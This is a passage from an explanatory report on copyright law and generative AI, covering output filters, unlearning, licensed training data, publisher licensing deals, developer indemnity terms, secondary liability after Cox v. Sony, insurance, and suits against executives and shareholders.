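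A filter works after training, comparing each reply with an index of protected text and blocking it before it reaches the user if too many words in a row match. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even a perfect filter can't make unlawful training lawful, because the infringement is complete as soon as the developer makes the copy. They assume that training without permission is unlawful, which US courts have not settled. Filters can also help developers defend against the training claim. Judge Alsup found Anthropic's training to be fair use partly because nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing copies.

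### Removing a book from a trained model

Cleaning has to come before training because a developer can't easily take a book out of a finished model. Training consists of many small steps. At each step t, the software measures the model's error L on a batch of text and adjusts the weights θ slightly to reduce it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ, batch t)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment and ∇L gives its direction. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a book in an early batch affects every later step. Subtracting that book's own adjustment at the end would therefore not give the developer the model it would have had without the book.

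Retraining from scratch without the book solves the problem, but the developer must pay for the full training again. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, include training the model to perform worse on the book until it stops reciting it. This can damage related abilities, and one of the studies that Tanzer cites against Adobe suggests that further training may bring the text back.

Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend that developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. If a source turns out to be unlawful, the developer can return to the last checkpoint from before training reached that source and continue with clean data. But developers usually shuffle their data, so 500,000 disputed books would be spread across the whole run, and the last clean checkpoint would be close to the start. A developer could instead train on its riskiest data last. If a training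 run costs $500 million and the disputed books appear only in the last tenth, redoing that part costs about $50 million.

This matters only if a court or regulator targets the model itself. The Bartz settlement did not require Anthropic to retrain anything. But in a 2021 privacy case, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures.

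### Models trained on openly licensed text

Some developers avoid most of these problems by training only on public-domain and openly licensed text. EleutherAI, which had included Books3 in The Pile, later worked with other groups on the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources such as research papers, government documents, computer code and old books. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

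Both models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. They did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or hobby sites. So developers can build a useful small model without unlicensed books. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and OpenAI used more than 10 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has shown that a model can be trained at that scale on openly licensed text, and there may not be enough of it. Harvard's collection of scanned public-domain books has nearly a million volumes, but most are more than a century old. Developers can add text written by existing models, though most of those models were trained on unlicensed work.

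Open licences also have conditions. Nearly all Creative Commons licences require credit to the author, which Schneider and colleagues note may be impossible for some training uses. In November 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that GitHub's coding assistant reproduced openly licensed code without the required credit. The judge dismissed most of their claims but let them continue with one for breach of the licence terms.

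People also post work under open licences without owning the copyright. A developer that trusts the label on a website may copy a pirated book marked as free to use and still be liable.

### Licensed developers that plaintiffs still sued

OpenAI had 24 public licensing deals by June 2026, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta, according to Media and the Machine. It was also the most-sued developer, with 23 US suits by the end of August. Anthropic had no public deals in June and had faced 13 suits. The most prominent chatbot company naturally attracts both licensing offers and lawsuits, so these figures don't show that licences attract suits. Comparing individual publishers is more useful.

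| Publisher | Companies that have agreed to pay it | Companies it has sued |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Amazon, Google | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity, Brave |
| CNN | Meta, Google | Perplexity |
| USA Today Co | Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity | OpenAI |

None of these publishers sued a company that had agreed to pay it. CNN's agreement with Google dates from October 2026 (Sicurella, 2026, *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*), so there has been little time for a dispute. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit against OpenAI by signing a licence, Tobitt reports, much as some record labels did with Suno and Udio.

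Licences therefore seem to lower the risk of lawsuits only from the publishers that sign them. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) says that direct deals typically go to publishers with well-known brands, which are also the most likely to be able to sue. A developer that pays them removes some of its best-funded opponents, but the deals don't prevent class actions by novelists or lawsuits like those that hundreds of local newspapers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

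One carelessly chosen dataset can expose a developer to a lawsuit even if its other data is clean. Adobe marketed its image generator, Firefly, as trained on its licensed stock library and on openly licensed and public-domain images, but authors sued the company over its SlimLM language models and their SlimPajama data. Firefly's data was also less clean than the marketing suggested. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the images came from AI generators, including Midjourney, because contributors had uploaded them to the stock library.

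Large companies have many teams, and each can choose its own data. If a company releases 50 models and each has an independent 2% chance of including a pirated dataset, the chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A small company with one model has a 2% chance. Large developers therefore need central control over data more than small ones do, and they are much more likely to be sued if a pirated dataset gets through.

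### Licence prices and small developers

The EFF, like the Justice Department, worries that these cases could leave only companies with "deep pockets" able to shape AI. Prices partly support this concern. Licensing News Corp's articles costs up to $50 million a year, two and a half times the value of a $20 million start-up.

Publishers could charge small developers less, since selling an article to one company doesn't stop them selling it to others. But even small deals cost money to negotiate. If each side spends $100,000 on lawyers, a $50,000 licence isn't worth signing for either of them. The problem is worse for web data because it has so many owners. If a crawl covered 10 million owners and each agreement took an hour of staff time at $50, the developer would spend $500 million before paying any of them.

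*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) summarises a 2024 economic model by Joshua Gans, in which licensing in advance is feasible for a small AI model trained on an identifiable collection, but not for one trained on the whole web. For web-scale models, Gans favours letting developers train but requiring them to compensate owners who can show harm.

A copyright owner may refuse to license even a small, identifiable collection, as Thomson Reuters did when Ross asked for a licence. A licensing requirement can therefore exclude a small rival no matter how much it offers to pay.

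Small publishers face the same obstacle when they sell licences. According to Brookings, local newspapers, specialist outlets and individual journalists are effectively absent from the licensing market. It favours collective or statutory licences. Under a statutory licence, any developer could use the work at a rate set by law. This would help small developers only if the rate rose with revenue or use, since a flat fee would again favour the largest companies.

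Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would stop AI development, writing that if companies need the books, they will find a way to pay for them. His case concerned Meta, which expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, but a start-up with no revenue can't borrow against forecasts like those.

Court rulings on training with bought books may matter more to new developers than the price of any licence. If such training is fair use, a new company can buy 500,000 books for about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. If it has to license them at the HarperCollins price, it needs $2.5 billion to compete with companies that trained on the same books without paying in advance.

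## Who pays when a released model leads to a suit

If a business publishes chatbot text that copies a novel, the novelist can sue the business, even though it had no say in how the developer trained the chatbot. Large developers therefore offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to pay the customer's legal fees and whatever the customer ends up owing. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google in offering one, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

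### From claim to payment

Suppose a furniture retailer prints a chatbot-written essay in its catalogue, and a novelist recognises two paragraphs as hers and sues the retailer. The retailer has to tell the developer promptly, because it can lose the developer's indemnity if it gives notice late. The developer checks whether the retailer paid for a covered product and met the conditions. If so, the developer chooses the lawyers, runs the defence and pays the judgment or settlement.

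The customer has little say in how the case ends. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer can reject a settlement only if it requires the customer to admit wrongdoing or take on continuing duties. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets OpenAI settle without the customer's consent if the customer accepts no liability, loses no rights and admits nothing. If the developer refuses to pay, both contracts send the dispute to private arbitration.

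If OpenAI expects an infringement claim, it promises to buy the necessary rights or change the service. If neither is practicable, it may end the contract and refund any unused prepayment.

Customers make promises in return. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer must defend Anthropic against claims over material the customer supplied. If the retailer pasted in a rival's brochure and asked Claude to rewrite it, the retailer might have to pay Anthropic's lawyers as well as its own.

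### What six companies promise

The table compares the terms that six companies offer to business customers.

| Company | What it covers | Who qualifies | Cap on payment | Conduct that can end cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output, and claims that the service itself infringes | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers | None | Editing the output, combining it with other products, ignoring filters |
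| Microsoft | Output | Commercial customers of covered products | None in its standard customer agreement | Switching off required filters, or having no test report where one is required |
| Google | Output and training data | Paying customers of listed services | None in its standard cloud agreement | Using output after a rights holder complains |
| Anthropic | Output and training data | Paying customers on commercial terms | None | Using output that the customer should know infringes |
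| Amazon | Output | Users of listed services, except some free tiers | None | Disabling filters, or continuing after a notice to stop |
| Adobe | Output | Customers whose agreement includes the indemnity | Depends on the agreement | Using output after Adobe says to stop |

Several companies also exclude trademark claims, and most exclude claims that arise from material the customer supplied.

Only Google and Anthropic expressly mention training data. Google Cloud says it will cover a customer whether a claim concerns the output or Google's use of data to build the model. Coverage for training claims is of limited use to customers, because a rights holder who objects to training would normally sue the developer, which did the copying.

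Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires businesses that build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service to instruct the model not to infringe, test their product for copied material and keep the results to show Microsoft if a claim arrives. If the product generates text, the business must also keep on a filter that blocks known protected passages. Ordinary Copilot users don't have to do any of this, since Microsoft controls the filters for them.

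The products a company excludes from its indemnity are a rough guide to what it considers risky. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude beta products and Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Two voice actors sued Lovo over the same kind of product. ChatGPT Business, sold to smaller organisations, also has no output indemnity. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers its own models but sells other companies' models under those companies' terms. In August 2026 it extended its cover to three more of its own services, including agents for security and software operations, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

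Adobe indemnifies customers more selectively. Its brochure for large businesses offers only an "opportunity" to obtain an indemnity, for some Firefly features under some contracts. Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) has since extended cover to images and other output from certain third-party models, but only in products whose terms refer to that document.

### One essay under two contracts

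The furniture retailer's case would end differently under OpenAI's contract than under Anthropic's. Suppose its staff shortened the chatbot's essay and changed a few names before printing it, but left the novelist's two paragraphs unchanged. The court awards her $30,000, and the defence costs $300,000.

OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer modified or transformed the output. Read literally, this exclusion covers even edits that had nothing to do with the copying, so the retailer could have to pay the full $330,000. It could argue to an arbitrator that OpenAI must have meant only edits that cause an infringement, but it would also be paying for its defence against the novelist at the same time.

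Anthropic's clause excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's changes. The copied paragraphs were already in Claude's reply, so Anthropic should pay the full amount.

If an employee had asked for an essay imitating the novelist and recognised her paragraphs in the reply, neither company would have to pay, because both exclude from coverage any output that the customer knew or should have known was infringing.

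In *DevLicOps*, Sharma, Wright and colleagues (2025) conclude that most firms using AI coding tools might do best to assume that the tools' terms give them no protection. Nearly all the clauses they read excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other products, which programmers do constantly. They argue that filters make this worse, because filtered code may be more generic and need more editing, which ends the protection. Their conclusion fits OpenAI's wording better than Anthropic's. AWS excludes claims that result from customising its model, but its list of exclusions doesn't mention editing the output.

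### Why the promise is worth more from a rich company

An uncapped indemnity is worth only as much as the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of facing a claim that costs $500,000. The developer should expect ten claims a year, costing $5 million in total. OpenAI could easily absorb that, but for a developer worth $20 million, the yearly cost would equal a quarter of the company's value.

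The claims would also probably arrive in clusters. A model that has memorised a popular book may reproduce it for hundreds of customers, and a single court ruling could prompt all their claims at once. A small developer can still promise unlimited cover, but a careful customer will see that the promise is nearly worthless. Having too little money to pay a judgment protects a small developer from suits, but it also makes selling to large businesses harder.

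The developer's promise to pay also moves liability towards the developer, which is richer. A novelist who sues the retailer soon faces the developer's lawyers, so she may as well sue the developer too. A retailer that could never pay a large award itself is also more worth suing if OpenAI or Anthropic will pay it.

I doubt that this explains many of the suits so far.

Authors first sued OpenAI months before it offered any indemnity, and nearly all the later suits concern training, for which the developer would be liable with or without an indemnity. Adding a customer as a defendant doesn't increase statutory damages, because US law allows one award per work against everyone jointly liable for the same infringement.

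### Customers who have been sued

Rights holders have sued a few businesses over AI output, but no developer appears to have announced paying an indemnity in such a suit. Settlements and arbitrations are usually private, so some payments may have gone unreported.

The best-known American example is Alcon Entertainment's suit against Tesla. Alcon, which produced *Blade Runner 2049*, sued in October 2024 over an image shown at the launch of Tesla's robotaxi. Alcon said it had refused permission to use the film, and alleged that Tesla then used AI to imitate one of its scenes. If that is true, an indemnity would be unlikely to help Tesla, because the company would have known it didn't have permission.

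In China, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company in February 2024 to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, because its website generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The company had bought the image generator from another provider.

Perplexity is also a customer, since it offers other developers' models alongside its own. But publishers are suing it mainly for copying articles it fetched itself and fed to the models, and indemnities normally exclude material the customer supplies.

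Suits against customers are probably rare because each is worth little. The retailer would owe one award for one novel, while a developer may owe an award for every book in its training data.

### Free users and people who download weights

Free users usually get no indemnity, and neither do many individuals who pay. The indemnity OpenAI announced in 2023 excluded both free and Plus users, according to *OpenAI promises to fund legal costs for ChatGPT users sued over copyright*. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover Anthropic's losses if they result from the user's breach of the terms, as ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows. Few rights holders would bother to sue a person over one chatbot reply, so the lack of indemnity seldom matters in practice.

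Who pays matters more to a business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Meta's Llama licence provides the model without warranty and requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of it. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models under the Apache licence, which also disclaims warranties but allows anyone who redistributes the software to offer their own indemnity.

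A developer has good reasons not to indemnify people who download its models. It earns no fee from a download, can't make the user keep a filter switched on, and may not know how many copies exist. Users who rent an open model through a large cloud company may not be covered either. Google Cloud's indemnity list, for example, includes only Google's own models.

A business can instead choose a model that is less likely to reproduce protected work. Sharma and colleagues suggest coding models such as StarCoder, which was trained on permissively licensed code. The business would still have to pay for its own defence if somebody sued.

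### Microsoft, Nvidia and liability for other people's copying

Under US copyright law, a company can be liable for someone else's copying. A company is contributorily liable if it deliberately helps another person infringe, and vicariously liable if it profits from infringement that it had the power to stop. The New York Times accuses Microsoft of both, and of copying its articles directly.

The Times sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI because, according to the complaint, Microsoft built and ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and sells products that use those models. In April 2025 Judge Stein declined to dismiss the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users.

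That claim has since become much harder to win. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared pirated music. Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers as customers because it wanted their subscription fees (Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026)). A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the vicarious claim and the damages, but upheld the contributory claim because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

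The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only if the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Knowing that customers will infringe isn't enough. All the justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that the Court should have kept a broader test, under which materially contributing to infringement could be enough (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

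People use ChatGPT for many lawful purposes, so the Times will struggle to show that OpenAI or Microsoft tailored it to infringement. The Supreme Court considered only contributory liability, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* notes, so its decision doesn't protect either company from claims over its own copying.

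Cox v. Sony could leave customers more exposed. In 2008 the federal appeal court in New York held that viewers, not the cable company, made the copies when they recorded programmes on the company's remote system. If a court treated chatbot replies the same way, the person who typed the request would be the direct infringer. The developer could then be liable only for contributing to the infringement, which is hard to prove since Cox, or vicariously. An indemnity would matter much more to customers, because they might be the only people a rights holder could successfully sue.

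Nvidia allegedly gave customers scripts that fetched one particular dataset, The Pile. Such a script is closer to a tailored service than a broadband connection is, which may help explain why Judge Tigar let the claim continue two months after the Cox decision. Nvidia can respond that pirated books made up only about an eighth of The Pile.

Publishers are still bringing contributory infringement claims. Elsevier and others included one in the suit they filed against Meta six weeks after the Supreme Court ruled, according to beSpacific.

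### What insurers will cover

Developers can't pass much of this risk to insurers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

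Insurers worry that one model could lead to many claims at the same time, which would ruin a small developer that offered indemnities. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point.

Customers may also lose insurance coverage. A standard American business liability policy covers some copyright claims over advertisements, so the furniture retailer might have turned to its insurer if OpenAI refused to pay. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk. A retailer whose policy included that exclusion would depend entirely on the developer's promise.

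Insurance might also not cover the largest awards, leaving a developer to pay them from its own funds. Courts can make these awards only for wilful infringement, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, bars insurers from paying for losses that a policyholder caused wilfully.

### Suits against executives and by shareholders

An executive who personally takes part in infringement is liable for it along with the company. On this basis, plaintiffs have sued Mark Zuckerberg alongside Meta, and Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann alongside Anthropic.

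More than 100 authors who had left the Bartz settlement sued Anthropic and both men on 17 June 2026. According to their lawyers' press release on EIN Presswire (2026), the authors accuse the men of much the same conduct that the music publishers alleged two months later, and allege that Mann also obtained Books3. The case covers nearly 500 works, so the maximum award is about $75 million, compared with about $1.5 million at the settlement's rate.

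Naming Amodei and Mann doesn't raise the $75 million, since they and Anthropic would owe it jointly. Companies commonly reimburse executives who acted in good faith for legal costs and damages. The authors may still gain from naming them, because evidence that a chief executive approved the downloads would help to prove wilfulness, and executives may press for a settlement to avoid testifying.

The lawyers filed soon after Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus, which suggests they were thinking about investors. They said investors deserved to know whether unresolved copyright claims were lowering the company's valuation.

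Shareholders have also started suing, and brought six of the suits on Lee's map. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, makes these suits hard to win. Shareholders generally have to show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by ignoring clear warnings or knowingly letting the company break the law, and a poor business decision isn't enough.

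Internal messages about pirated books could be better evidence for shareholders than for most plaintiffs, because directors are not allowed to knowingly break the law, even when it is profitable. But directors have a plausible defence, because it is still disputed whether training on those books was illegal.

Shareholders can also sue on their own behalf if a company misled them about its legal risks and the share price fell when the truth came out. Anthropic has faced that risk since its shares began trading in November, although it warned investors about copyright suits in its prospectus.
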